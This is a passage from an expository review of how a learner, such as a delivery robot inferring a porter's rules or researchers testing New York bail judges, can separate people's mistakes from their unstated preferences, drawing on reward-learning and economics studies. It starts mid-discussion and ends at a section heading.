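A driving simulation shows why. A driver planning seven steps ahead merged between two other cars under all four candidate rewards, so the learner found out almost nothing about how much the driver valued speed. A driver planning three steps ahead went off the road to overtake when the reward for speed was high enough, and merged otherwise. Watching this driver raised the typical probability that the learner gave to the true reward from 25% to roughly 50%.

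Behaviour is informative about the reward when it changes with the reward. Suppose the penalty for entering the room is either 3 points or 5. A perfect porter goes around in both cases. A porter with β = 1 crosses on 27% of deliveries if the penalty is 3 and on 5% if it is 5, so how often she crosses is evidence of the size of the penalty. A porter who believes the door is locked goes around whatever the true reward is, so her route is no evidence of the penalty.

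When the learner wrongly assumed that everyone chose noisily with β = 10, its inferences became much worse, and sometimes it would have done better to ignore the demonstrations and keep its prior. For instance, a short-sighted person may head for a small reward nearby because a larger one is beyond her planning horizon. The learner then infers that she values the small reward nearly as much as the large one. The robot that reached 97% after three detours may have made the same kind of error.

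But the model doesn't have to be exact. In many of the tests, knowing the type of bias but not its strength still gave better results than assuming noisy choice. Even confusing a short horizon with heavy discounting was better than ignoring short-sightedness altogether. This is encouraging where people share a well-studied bias, but less so for the porter, because the robot would have to know what she believes about one particular door.

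### Learning the planner from data

A learner could also try to learn how people plan by watching them, without a list of biases. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* tested this with a neural network that either learns from tasks with known rewards or starts out as a near-perfect planner. Both versions assume the demonstrator plans the same way in similar settings. When some rewards are known, the learner freezes the trained network and adjusts the unknown rewards until the network's predictions match the demonstrator's behaviour in the remaining tasks.

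The researchers used 12 kinds of simulated demonstrator, some biased, some noisy and some both. They measured how much of the maximum reward a robot would earn by planning perfectly for the inferred reward:

| How the learner models the demonstrator | Average share of maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Assumes perfect planning | 67% |
| Assumes noisy choice | 80% |
| Learns the planner, with some rewards known | 90% |
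| Learns the planner, starting from a perfect one | 86% |
| Learns the planner from a random start | 3% |

Learning the planner helped, but the network planned imprecisely. When the demonstrator was perfect, the learned versions earned about 87%, while a learner that used an exact planning algorithm earned 98%. The researchers concluded in 2019 that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning the biases, though better networks could change that.

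Better networks wouldn't improve the result in the last row of the table. The randomly started network inferred almost useless rewards, even though it predicted a perfect demonstrator's moves on new maps more accurately than the version that started from a perfect planner (72% versus 64%).

For the porter, tasks with known rewards would mainly improve the prior. If the manager has confirmed that 20 other rooms are open and the porter persistently avoids two of them, the 10% prior on a false belief would be reasonable. If she avoided only one in a hundred, the robot could use 1%, and its belief in a ban could rise to 83%. This assumes that she is as well informed about this room as about the others.

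Some systematic mistakes disappear with practice. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study how to infer the reward of someone who is still learning the task in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*. They consider demonstrators whose average regret falls towards zero, and demonstrators whose behaviour converges to the noisy-choice model. In each case they either prove guarantees for inference methods or show that none is possible.

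If the porter's average regret had to fall towards zero, endless detours would be strong evidence of a ban, because each one would lose her 2 points under the stated reward. But if she never tries the handle, she may never find out that the door is unlocked.

### Low rationality as a warning sign

A learner can estimate β instead of fixing it in advance, and treat a low value as a warning. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) reason that a person who seems nearly random under every reward the robot can represent may care about something the robot has no feature for. Their robot infers the reward and β together, and can stop and ask for clarification if β is low for every candidate reward.

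Twelve people guided a robot arm as it carried a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table. The robot could represent three features: efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. When people tried to keep the cup away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave a high β and the right reward. The robot had no feature for distance from a person's body, and when people tried to keep the cup away from themselves, β was low for every reward.

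Two further tests showed how the warning can fail. From a different starting position, some of the routes that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop. The robot concluded with high confidence that these routes were meant to protect the laptop, so it gave no warning about the missing feature. In the other test, people tried to keep the cup close to the table. The best route by the robot's measure dropped straight to the table and stayed there, but most people lowered the cup gradually, so their demonstrations looked noisy even though the robot had the right feature. The robot needed all 12 demonstrations to identify the reward clearly.

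Bobu and colleagues also used the estimate while people physically corrected a moving arm. The less the robot could explain a correction, the less it changed its reward. In a study with another 12 people, this reduced regret when the robot lacked the relevant feature and made no significant difference when the robot had that feature. The robot avoided learning something false, but it still didn't learn what the person wanted. If a correction comes from an unstated constraint, a robot that discounts the correction will keep breaking the constraint.

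A low β alone isn't enough to tell noise from an unstated constraint, because β depends on how much reward the demonstrator gives up, regardless of where she gives it up. Suppose a building has two rooms, and crossing either one instead of going around it saves 2 points. One porter tosses a coin at each room to decide whether to cross, while another always crosses the first and always goes around the second. Both go around half the time, so the best-fitting β is zero for both.

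The robot can tell these porters apart by where they take detours. If each porter visits each room ten times, the coin-tosser has about a one in a million chance of producing the second porter's pattern. The second porter's detours are therefore systematic, but the robot can't tell from the pattern whether a ban or a false belief causes them. Scattered detours don't prove carelessness either. If a room is off limits only during meetings and the robot can't see the calendar, a porter who obeys the rule perfectly will look random.

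It would help to measure β on tasks where nothing is missing from the reward. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* gives people a known reward, asks them to act on it, and chooses the β that best fits their responses. It fits a separate β to each kind of feedback, since choosing the better of two routes may be much easier than demonstrating one. In a study with seven people, who gave demonstrations using deliberately slippery controls, fitting β improved the rewards inferred from demonstrations. It did not worsen those inferred from comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly anyway.

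Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it, because the learner then treats mistakes as strong evidence about the reward. If the porter's β is really 0.5 but the robot assumes 2, one detour in the original comparison between a ban and slips would raise the robot's belief in a ban to 75% instead of 16%.

Fitting β also helped with some systematic biases. In simulations, it improved inference from short-sighted demonstrators but not from optimistic ones. For optimists, the best-fitting β varied with the reward, so a value measured on one task was a poor guide to the next.

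The delivery robot could use a test of this kind to learn whether the porter is generally careless. Suppose she shows a β of about 1 in rooms she has been told are open, but goes around this room every time. Carelessness is then a poor explanation, and the robot is left with two others, the ban and the false belief, at odds of one to two. The test assumes that people can set aside their own preferences and pursue the reward they were given.

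### Options and outcomes the demonstrator got wrong

The porter may have no opinion about the lock because she has never thought of going through the room. If the corridor is the only route she considers, she takes it whether or not there is a ban, so her detour isn't evidence of a ban. Freedman and colleagues, whose shopper overlooked the cheaper peanuts, classify the ways a learner can be wrong about which options a person considered.

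Some of these errors do no harm on average. If the best option is on both the person's list and the robot's, leaving other options off the robot's list can make its inferences better or worse. Adding options the person never considered has the opposite effect. Across many cases, the gains and losses cancel out.

The most harmful case in the simulations was when the person had overlooked the best option and their list of options only partly overlapped with the robot's. The person's choice can then be the worst option on the robot's list. In a grid world with lava, this can lead the robot to infer that the person likes lava.

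The same could happen with the porter. Suppose she considers only the corridor, at −6, and an outside staircase, at −9, and takes the corridor because it is the better of the two. If the robot thinks her options were the room and the corridor, it sees her take the slower one and may infer that she likes long walks. If the robot also counts the staircase as an option, it sees her avoid the slowest route, which is some evidence that she wants to save time.

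People can also know their options but misunderstand what will happen if they take them. Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026), in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, tested how this affects feedback in a randomised trial with 211 participants. They first gave participants an understanding of how movement worked in a grid world, then changed that understanding with written instructions. Participants' beliefs influenced their feedback when they chose between two routes, corrected a route or decided whether to switch a robot off.

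These results suggest that collecting a different kind of feedback won't remove a false belief from the data. A porter who wrongly thinks a room is locked will take the corridor herself, and she may also say it is the better route and stop a robot that heads for the door. If the robot treats these as three independent signs that the room is off limits, it counts one false belief three times. The trial used a simple artificial world, so it doesn't show how common or large the effect is in real workplaces.

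### Several demonstrators with different mistakes

If different people make different mistakes, a learner can use one person's knowledge to make up for another's ignorance. Kim and colleagues published a method in May 2026 that does this without modelling any particular bias. It keeps only the rewards under which every demonstrator stays within her declared limit on regret. With finitely many states and actions, these limits are linear conditions on the reward, so standard optimisation software can search the remaining rewards.

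The first guarantee bounds how badly the truly ideal policy could score under any reward left in the set. If the declared limits are true, its regret is at most the distance between ideal behaviour and some mixture of the demonstrators' behaviour, plus the average limit for that mixture. The bound is useful when some such mixture comes close to the ideal.

The second guarantee holds even if no demonstrator is close to the ideal, as long as, for every seriously wrong reward, some demonstrator's limit would rule it out. The limits therefore have to be fairly tight, and the demonstrators have to reveal different things. Kim and colleagues also construct cases in which maximum entropy IRL, the approach behind the noisy-choice model, keeps a fixed error while their own bound becomes as small as desired.

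A grid-world experiment tested demonstrators who each knew only one of the grid's 20 shortcuts. With one demonstrator, the ideal policy had a regret of 0.389 under the inferred reward, and with 20 demonstrators this fell to 0.043. For maximum entropy IRL, the regret fell only from 0.564 to 0.550. That method favours what demonstrators do most often, and 19 of the 20 ignored any given shortcut.

They found a similar pattern when training a language model on arithmetic tasks with five tools. Each demonstrator could use only one tool correctly. As the number of demonstrators rose from one to five, the learned model went from preferring the correct answer to a nearly correct one 64% of the time to 75%.

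In the delivery example, suppose the robot is estimating the penalty for entering the room and assumes that no porter loses more than 3 points. The first porter loses only 2 points by taking the detour even if there is no penalty, so the detour is consistent with any penalty. If a second porter crosses the room, the penalty can be at most 5 points, because a higher one would make her lose more than 3. That excludes the 52-point ban and suggests that the first porter was mistaken or had only a mild preference.

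This works only if the porters have different beliefs. If they all read the same out-of-date notice, they will all go around the room, and a hundred porters will rule out no more possible rewards than one would. The limits on regret also have to be right. Kim and colleagues suggest tuning unknown limits, starting with loose ones and tightening them while monitoring performance. But if the room really is forbidden and the second porter is breaking the rule, her true regret is 50 points, and a declared limit of 3 makes the robot discard the true reward.

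## Can mistakes be separated from unstated aims in real decisions?

The porter repeats one choice, and the robot never sees what would have happened if she had gone through the room. Some professionals, however, make thousands of varied decisions, and records show the outcomes of many of them. In bail hearings, a well-studied case, a judge decides whether to release a defendant until trial, largely by predicting whether he would return to court. Suppose she detains someone whose file suggests a low risk of failing to return. She may have misjudged the risk, or she may care about something missing from the data.

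### Omitted payoffs and hidden outcomes

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, compared New York City judges with an algorithm that predicts what defendants will do if released. Such comparisons can suffer from what they called omitted payoff bias, in which the algorithm predicts a different outcome from the one the judge bases her decision on. For example, a judge may detain a man who is sure to return to court but likely to assault his partner in the meantime. An algorithm that scores only court attendance would count the detention as an error. Court attendance acts as the stated reward here, and it omits the partner's safety.

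New York law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would not return to court. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, points out that such a narrow mandate reduces the omitted payoff problem. It can't eliminate the problem, because judges may still weigh things the law requires them to ignore.

The data also don't show whether a detained defendant would have come back to court. Researchers can't infer this from released defendants with similar files, because the judge may have detained one defendant and released another over something she noticed at the hearing. *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (2026) says that judging the quality of decisions in such settings is sometimes impossible, and it compares the decision maker with an adviser who proposes alternatives.

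### Which decisions could an accurate judge have made?

Under the definition in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2022), a judge makes systematic prediction mistakes only if no combination of permitted preferences and extra information could have led an accurate judge to the same decisions.

In the model, the judge reads the file, picks up private information at the hearing and arrives at a probability p that the defendant would miss court. Releasing someone who then misses court has a cost of a, and detaining someone who would have returned has a cost of b. Only the ratio of the costs matters, so we can set a + b = 1. She releases the defendant if that has the lower expected cost:

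p × a ≤ (1 − p) × b, which simplifies to p ≤ b

So b is the highest risk she will accept. Her predictions must be right on average for each kind of file, but the model puts no limit on what she might have learned at the hearing.

This still allows too much to rule anything out. If b can differ for every kind of file, a judge who detains reliable people and releases habitual absentees has a low b for the former and a high b for the latter. Rambachan proves that such preferences can explain any decisions, provided that the detained defendants of each kind could have been at least as risky as the released ones. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem suggests a similar result. Fixing b isn't enough either if the hidden outcomes could be anything, because everyone the judge detained might have fled if released, and she might have been able to tell.

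Rambachan therefore adds an exclusion restriction, an assumption that certain characteristics affect the judge's predictions but not her preferences. For instance, she may be more lenient towards young people on principle but treat a record of missed court dates only as a sign of risk. This assumption is normative. Researchers can defend it with earlier studies or the law, or they can try several versions and see whether the answer changes.

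The restriction makes a test possible. Among defendants who are alike in every way that may affect her preferences, the judge applies a single b. Given what she knows, everyone she releases has a risk of b or less, and everyone she detains has a risk of b or more. The same must hold for averages, so the people she releases from one group can't miss court more often than the people she detains from another group would have. If they do, she has misranked the groups, and no value of b or private information can explain it. Rambachan also proves that, in this model, if there is no misranking, some combination of preferences and information explains her decisions.

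### A judge with two groups of defendants

Suppose a judge hears 2,000 cases. The defendants are all of the same race and age group, but half have never missed a court date and half have missed several.

| | Never missed court | Missed court several times |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Released | 600 | 500 |
| Missed court after release | 30 (5%) | 200 (40%) |
| Detained | 400 | 500 |
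| Would have missed court if released | Unknown | Unknown |

Her colleagues' decisions help to estimate how many of the defendants she detained would have missed court. If a rota assigns cases at random, every judge sees the same mix of defendants. Suppose the most lenient judges release 900 of every 1,000 defendants who have never missed court, and 70 of those 900 then miss it. Even if all the other 100 would have missed court too, the total is at most 170 per 1,000. The same limit applies to the stricter judge's 1,000 cases. Of the defendants she released, 30 missed court, so at most 140 of the 400 she detained would have done so, or 35%.

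She has therefore released people with a 40% risk and detained people whose risk was at most 35%. The releases require a b of at least 0.40, but the detentions require a b of at most 0.35. If she had instead detained 100 randomly chosen people from the first group and released 100 randomly chosen people from the second, these 200 people would have missed court at most 35 times on average instead of 40, with the same number of people in jail.

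The result depends on how lenient the strict judge's colleagues are. If the most lenient judges released only 800 of every 1,000 defendants who had never missed court, and 60 of those released then missed it, the limit would be 260 per 1,000. As many as 230 of the strict judge's 400 detainees, or 57.5%, might then have missed court, so she would pass the test with the same decisions.

A judge can also pass the test while misjudging every defendant's risk. If she believes every defendant's odds of missing court are twice what they are, she makes the same decisions as an accurate judge with a lower b. The test can detect errors in how she compares defendants, but not an error that applies equally to all of them.

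### Judges in New York City

Rambachan applied the test to arrests in New York City between November 2008 and November 2013. The main sample has about 569,000 cases and 265 judges, and the test covers the 25 judges who heard the most cases, at least 5,000 each. These 25 released 74% of defendants, and about 15% of those released missed court. Judges rotate through shifts on a calendar, so cases are assigned to them almost at random within a given courtroom and shift. Rambachan checked whether lenient and strict judges received similar defendants, and found a statistically significant imbalance only among young Black defendants.

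The files were too detailed to compare directly. Even with every item reduced to two values, there were 134,062 kinds of defendant and only about four cases of each. Rambachan trained a model on other judges' cases to predict who would miss court, and used it to sort defendants into ten bands of risk. The test then compared the people a judge released in the five riskier bands with the people she detained in the five safer ones.

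| Characteristics that may affect preferences | Judges who fail | Judges who fail before correction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 48% |
| Race | 24% | 48% |
| Race and age | 20% | 48% |
| Race and felony charge | 32% | 56% |

The correction accounts for testing 25 judges at once, since some would otherwise fail by chance. The corrected figures are cautious lower limits, and Rambachan's 2024 article also puts the share at 20% or more, or at least five of the 25 judges. These were the busiest judges, so the share may not hold for the other 240.

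For every judge who failed before correction, the largest misranking involved the two safest or two riskiest bands, and most of these misrankings concerned Black defendants. Where the estimates were informative, they indicated that judges underreact to differences in risk. For example, suppose one defendant's risk is 80% and another's is 20%. Their odds are 4 to 1 and 1 to 4, which differ by a factor of 16. A judge who underreacts might put the risks at 67% and 33%, which makes the odds differ by a factor of only four.

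In *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, a University of Chicago Crime Lab report, Rambachan and Ludwig (2024) tried other definitions of what judges want to prevent. When judges could give separate weights to missed court dates, arrests for non-violent crimes and arrests for violent crimes, at least 20% of them still failed. When the outcome was either missing court or any new arrest, at least 64% failed. So a concern about crime, probably the most obvious omitted payoff, doesn't seem to explain the failures.

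Among judges who failed the test before correction when race and age could affect preferences, the median judge made prediction mistakes in an estimated minimum of 31% of cases.

### What a failed test shows

Rambachan and Ludwig warn that the test jointly checks the claims that the judge predicts accurately and that the exclusion restriction is true. If the judge fails the test, at least one claim is false, but the result doesn't show which. If the restriction is false, an apparent mistake may be a preference.

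Their example is a defendant's family circumstances, which a judge may learn at the hearing but the data don't record. Suppose that many defendants who have missed several court dates are single parents who couldn't find childcare, and that the judge hates to separate them from their children. She might knowingly accept a 45% risk for single parents and only 30% for everyone else. She would then fail the test even though she had judged every defendant's risk correctly.

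This explanation works only if the omitted circumstance makes defendants more likely to miss court and the judge more reluctant to detain them, or makes defendants less likely to miss court and the judge more willing to detain them. If single parents were unusually reliable, the judge's sympathy for them wouldn't explain why she released such risky people. This requirement makes some alternative explanations less plausible, but it doesn't rule them out. The different versions of the test in New York don't either, because they vary only which recorded characteristics may affect preferences.

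A failure means something slightly different if the exclusion restriction comes from the law. The judge has then either mispredicted or considered something she was supposed to ignore. An auditor might object to both, but a machine built to learn what she wants still has to distinguish between them.

Other methods also need to assume something about preferences or errors. *Revealed Information* (2024) can check decisions without data on how detained defendants would have behaved, but the researcher must specify the judge's preferences and prior beliefs. Kanaya and Taylor (2025), in *Using a Special Regressor to Identify Type I and Type II Error*, estimate rates of unobserved errors, with miscarriages of justice as their example. They too rely on an exclusion restriction, and if that restriction is in doubt, they get only upper or lower limits on the rates.

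### Replacing decisions with an algorithm

Rambachan then simulated having an algorithm decide in place of the judges who failed. The algorithm released defendants whose predicted risk was below a cut-off, which depended on how bad a needless detention was compared with a missed court date. Since some outcomes were hidden, Rambachan compared the worst results consistent with the data for the algorithm and for the judges.

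Replacing these judges in every case improved the worst-case result for most cut-offs. But it gave no improvement, or did harm, when a needless detention counted between 0.3 and 0.8 times as much as a missed court date. For some weightings, it made the worst-case result up to 25% worse. Replacing the judges only in the two safest and two riskiest bands never worsened the worst-case result, and sometimes improved it by up to 20%. In the middle bands, the judges may have had useful information that the algorithm lacked. Replacing judges who had passed the test could also do harm.

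These simulations support overriding the judges in some cases and deferring to them in others, but only if the score counts everything that matters. The score covers missed court dates and needless detentions. If a judge released risky defendants to keep them with their children, the algorithm would score better by detaining them, and the score would omit the harm to the children. Rambachan and Ludwig add that real risk tools advise judges rather than replace them, and that New York changed its bail rules substantially in 2019, after the period they studied.

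### Using bets to reveal beliefs

Another approach is to measure beliefs separately from the decision. *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* (Kőszegi and Rabin, 2008) proposes doing this with bets. Suppose someone has just seen a fair coin land heads six times and can bet on the next flip. A correct bet on heads gives her a 55% chance of winning a dollar, while a correct bet on tails gives her a 45% chance. If she chooses tails, she must think its probability is above 55%, assuming she wants the dollar equally however the coin lands.

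A more precise version uses a randomly drawn number r between 0 and 1. A bet on an event pays a dollar with probability 1 − r if the event happens. A bet against it pays a dollar with probability r if it doesn't. Someone who thinks the event has probability p expects to win the dollar with probability p × (1 − r) if she bets on the event and (1 − p) × r if she bets against it. Betting on the event is therefore better exactly when r is below p, so the value of r at which she switches sides shows how probable she thinks the event is.

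The observer then compares this belief with the true probability. If they differ, either she is mistaken or she has an odd preference, such as enjoying bets on tails after a run of heads. Kőszegi and Rabin think the mistake is usually the more sensible explanation, and recognizing it can help reveal what she wants in other choices. Suppose that after six heads she asks for blueberries if the next flip is tails and huckleberries if it is heads. If we know she expects tails, we can infer that she prefers blueberries. In *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis* (2007), they add that a theory of her mistake predicts choices in new situations, whereas an observer has to invent a taste for betting on tails afterwards to fit what she did.

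One proposal is to use bets to study small investors who lose money by trading too often. These investors may enjoy trading, or they may think they can pick winners. If they also bet that the shares they buy will beat other shares, a false belief is the more likely explanation.

In the bail example, researchers could ask the judge to bet on old cases whose outcomes they know. If she bets as though a history of missed court dates hardly matters, she is probably misjudging risk. If her bets are accurate but she still releases the riskier group, she probably has another aim.

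A bet would also help the delivery robot. After three detours, it puts the probability of a ban at 33% and the probability that the porter mistakenly believes the door is locked at 66%. It offers her a small prize for correctly guessing whether the handle will open the door. The robot assumes that a porter who thinks the door is locked would bet that it won't open 95% of the time, and that any other porter would do so 10% of the time. The probability of a ban then rises to 88% if she bets that the door will open and falls to 5% if she bets that it won't.

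But a porter who wrongly believes in a ban may also bet that the door will open, and the calculation doesn't account for her. To detect her mistake, the robot would need her to bet on whether the ban exists, and someone would have to check the rule to settle that bet. The robot would then know whether the ban applies to this room, though it would also have learned something about how well informed the porter is.

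Kőszegi and Rabin also point out that a bet is a poor measure of belief if the person already has a stake in the result. An investor who would be poorer after a market crash may bet on one, even if she doesn't expect it, because she would need the money more then. A bet can also reveal a mistake without showing what caused it. They imagine a pregnant woman who would now choose to give birth without anaesthetics, and predicts that she will, but asks for them during labour. If she underestimated the pain, her later choice is better for her, but if she wanted all along to avoid anaesthetics and lacked the self-control, her earlier choice is better.

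### What uncertain choices reveal about preferences

If the learner knows the risks a person faces, it can try to infer how she weighs different errors. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) studies this problem, called inverse decision theory. In its main example, a doctor decides whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Let c be how bad it is to treat someone who isn't having one, and 1 − c how bad it is to fail to treat someone who is. The best rule is to treat whenever the probability of a heart attack is at least c. A doctor who starts treating at 10% therefore considers a missed heart attack nine times as bad as a needless treatment.

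The learner finds c by looking for the probability at which the doctor switches from not treating to treating. Obvious cases are no use for this, because every doctor treats a patient who is certainly having a heart attack, whatever her c. Laidlaw and Russell prove that c is impossible to identify if all cases are certain. For an optimal doctor, the number of decisions that is enough to find c to within ε, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, is

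ln(2/δ) ÷ (d × ε)

where d measures how common cases near the threshold are. If the risks are spread evenly from 0 to 1, then d = 1, and 74 decisions are enough to find c to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. If cases near the threshold are ten times rarer, the number is about 740.

The method can also work for a doctor who doesn't use all the evidence. Suppose she looks only at blood pressure and heart rate but makes the best decisions she can from those. If the learner is told which measurements she uses, it can recalculate each patient's risk from those alone and find the switching point as before. If it isn't told, it can still recover c, provided that a doctor with a different c, using different evidence, couldn't imitate her too closely. The number of decisions it needs then grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε.

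Laidlaw and Russell show that if the learner knows only that the doctor's decisions are nearly optimal, meaning that her expected loss is close to the minimum, even unlimited data won't identify c exactly. The learner needs to know something about the form of the doctor's mistakes as well as their size.

The positive results don't cover every kind of mistake. A doctor who thinks every risk is twice what it is, and treats when she believes it has reached 20%, starts treating at a true risk of 10%. The method would infer that she considers a missed heart attack nine times as bad as a needless treatment, when she considers it four times as bad. It also assumes that the learner has the true risks, which are rarely known in practice and are especially hard to estimate when the decision itself hides the outcome.

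Laidlaw and Russell suggest estimating c separately for different groups, for example to see whether a doctor uses a different threshold for patients without insurance. They would interpret a different threshold as a difference in how the doctor weighs errors. The bail judge's thresholds also differ, at least 40% for defendants who have often missed court and at most 35% for those who never have. Rambachan's test counts that difference as misprediction because, under its exclusion restriction, the judge's preferences are the same for both groups.

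## Does asking or informing the demonstrator settle it?

After three detours, the robot gives a 33% probability to a ban on the room and 66% to the porter wrongly thinking the door is locked. More detours would barely change either figure. But the robot can try the handle, find the door unlocked, and tell her.

### Correcting a belief

Suppose the porter hears that the room is unlocked and still goes around. A porter who obeys a ban would almost certainly do that, locked or not. A porter who avoided the room only because of the lock can now take either route, and with β = 1 she goes around just 12% of the time. The probability of a ban therefore rises from 33% to about 80%, and a second detour would raise it to 97%. If she crosses the room instead, the probability drops to almost zero, or to about 2% if porters break real rules on one delivery in twenty.

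All this assumes she believes the robot. If there is a 30% chance she doesn't, perhaps because it has been wrong about doors before, the first detour raises the probability of a ban only to 56%. Further detours can't raise it above 62.5%, because a porter who still thinks the door is locked will go around every time. Holding the door open in front of her would be a better test than telling her.

She may also read too much into the message. "The room is unlocked" can sound like permission to use it, so a porter who has obeyed a real ban for months might conclude that someone has lifted the ban. She would then cross the room, and the robot would wrongly infer there had never been a ban.

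The message also corrects only one belief. Suppose there was initially a 2% chance that she wrongly believes there is a ban, with that 2% taken from the share for slips. The message about the lock doesn't affect this belief, so the first detour after it raises the probability of a real ban to 61% instead of 80%, and no number of further detours can raise it above 71%. To correct her belief about the ban, the robot would have to tell her that there isn't one, which it can't honestly do unless it already knows that.

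Asking her why she goes around has the same limit, since she will say the room is off limits whether or not she is right about the rule. But her answer can point to something the robot can check, such as a notice on the door or the name of the person who told her. If she says she thought the door was locked, the robot has probably found her mistake.

### Letting people revise their choices

In a more general version of this test, economists show people that their choices conflict with a rule and let them decide which to keep. In the main experiment of *When Choices Are Mistakes* (Nielsen and Rehbeck, 2022), 110 people, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, first considered six rules from the theory of rational choice. For each rule, they could have it applied for them in a later choice between lotteries or make that choice themselves. They then answered 33 questions about lotteries,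 many taken from earlier studies in which people had broken the rules.

Finally, they saw each conflict between a rule they had selected and their lottery choices. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything as it was. Any decision, original or revised, could determine their payment, so they had a reason to take each one seriously.

| Rule | What it requires | Selected the rule | Conflicts: changed lottery choices | Conflicts: dropped the rule | Conflicts: left as they were |
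|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | Take the lottery with the better chance of beating any given sum | 90% | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| Consistency | Choose the same way when the same pair comes up again | 85% | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Transitivity | If you choose A over B and B over C, choose A over C | 83% | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Irrelevant alternatives | If you choose A from A, B and C, choose A over B | 83% | 78% | 2% | 19% |
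| Independence | If you choose A over B, choose a mix of A and C over the same mix of B and C | 83% | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Branch independence | If two lotteries share a prize, changing it in both should not change your choice | 82% | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| All six | | about 85% | 47% | 13% | 37% |

In the few remaining conflicts, people made changes that didn't fit any of these categories. Nielsen and Rehbeck interpret the 47% as mistaken lottery choices. By their definition, breaking a rule is a mistake if the person would stop once she understood the rule and what her choices implied. This relies on the normative assumption that the revised choice is closer to what she wants because she made it with more information.

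People might select rules for other reasons, such as pleasing the experimenter, saving effort or liking rules in general. To test this, Nielsen and Rehbeck paired each of the six rules with a control rule that had the opposite conclusion. The control for transitivity, for example, says that someone who chooses A over B and B over C should choose C over A. The controls had the same format and payments, so these other reasons should have applied to them too. People selected the controls about 11% of the time. When people resolved a conflict between a rule and their lottery choices by changing only one of them, they kept the rule 79% of the time for ordinary rules and 36% of the time for controls.

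In a follow-up with 500 people online, however, participants changed their choices to fit a bad rule about as often as a good one. The follow-up covered only independence and its control, and 75% selected the rule while 25% selected its opposite. When their choices conflicted with independence, participants changed their choices 31% of the time and dropped the rule 24%. For the control rule, the figures were 31% and 22%. A revision of this kind is therefore weak evidence that the original choice was a mistake.

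Nielsen and Rehbeck also gave the online group a test of puzzles with tempting wrong answers. People with below-average scores changed their choices to fit independence about twice as often as they dropped it, while people with above-average scores did each about equally often. This may be because some people defer to a rule when they find a choice difficult. A porter who is unsure of herself might likewise agree with whatever the robot suggests.

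The conflicts that people left unresolved are also hard to interpret. Some people may have wanted to follow a rule in general but make an exception in a particular case, and others may have been tired. In the main experiment, people left 31% of conflicts unresolved at their first opportunity to revise and 40% at their last, although that difference could be due to chance. In a version where people had to pay a dollar to turn down a rule and choose for themselves, the figure rose from 33% to 65%. A learner that treats "no change" as a considered answer would often mistake fatigue for a preference.

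### Are the violations intentional after all?

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in a later experiment, *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, in which 237 people in Bonn considered four of these rules. They left out the control rules because critics had suggested that these absurd alternatives made the ordinary rules look better. They called each rule a "choice assistant" and let all participants, including those who had turned the rule down or never broken it, revise every choice. Participants selected dominance 83% of the time, transitivity 68%, consistency 54% and branch independence 40%.

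Herweg and colleagues counted a violation as a mistake if the person changed her choices to fit the rule and ended up endorsing it, and as intentional if she kept breaking the rule and ended up rejecting it. About a quarter of the 948 combinations of person and rule met one of these definitions, and 70% of those were intentional.

Part of the disagreement comes from whom each study counted. Nielsen and Rehbeck offered revisions only to people who had selected a rule and then broken it, which excludes anyone who had rejected the rule from the start. When Herweg and colleagues applied the same restriction to their own data, the intentional share fell by about 30 points for every rule:

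| Rule | Intentional share, everyone | Intentional share, only people who first selected the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance | 45% | 13% |
| Transitivity | 73% | 43% |
| Consistency | 75% | 45% |
| Branch independence | 91% | 63% |

The narrower way of counting excludes the people most likely to break a rule on purpose, but the wider one can treat inaction as intentional. In about 70% of the cases that Herweg and colleagues classed as intentional, the person had turned the rule down at the start and never changed her mind about it, so she could have left everything as it was and still been counted. Turning down a rule is also weak evidence of disagreeing with it because, as Nielsen and Rehbeck point out, someone who expects to follow a rule anyway has little reason to have her choices made for her according to it.

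The gap remains even when the same kinds of people are compared. Among the conflicts that people resolved in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, they dropped the rule 42% of the time for dominance, 7% for transitivity and never for branch independence, although the last group had only 22 conflicts. In Bonn the order was reversed, and people were least likely to abandon dominance. The two experiments used different lotteries and explained the rules differently. They also used different consistency rules, and the one in Bonn concerned lotteries with identical odds laid out in different ways. These differences make it impossible to say how much the control rules mattered.

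Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed Nielsen and Rehbeck's data and ran a new experiment with 451 people on irrelevant alternatives. They confirmed that people want to follow the rules. But they found evidence that people see their violations as mistakes for irrelevant alternatives and transitivity, but not for the other four rules. They suggest that people may fail to recognise violations of the more complicated rules even when someone points them out. If so, some violations that look intentional are mistakes the person still hasn't understood.

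The evidence is therefore strongest for simple rules, where people can easily see the conflict. That is mildly encouraging for the delivery robot, since a porter can understand "the door is unlocked" much more easily than a rule about mixtures of lotteries. But none of these experiments tested beliefs about the world. Participants knew the odds and only had to say whether they stood by their choices, while the porter may be wrong about a fact.

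In an earlier version of the Bonn paper, Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2024) ask whether people who break the rules would want someone rational to choose for them. Selecting a rule in these experiments amounts to that kind of delegation. But willingness to delegate also depends on who or what will choose. According to *Trust in interactions with AI systems*, a summary from the Swiss economics institute TWI, most people in a lottery experiment would delegate to an algorithm that maximised the expected payout, but markedly fewer would delegate to one that tried to follow their past choices while avoiding obviously poor options. A robot that learns from a porter is closer to the second algorithm. If she refuses to let it choose for her, she may distrust the method rather than object to the route.

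### Answers that depend on how the question is put

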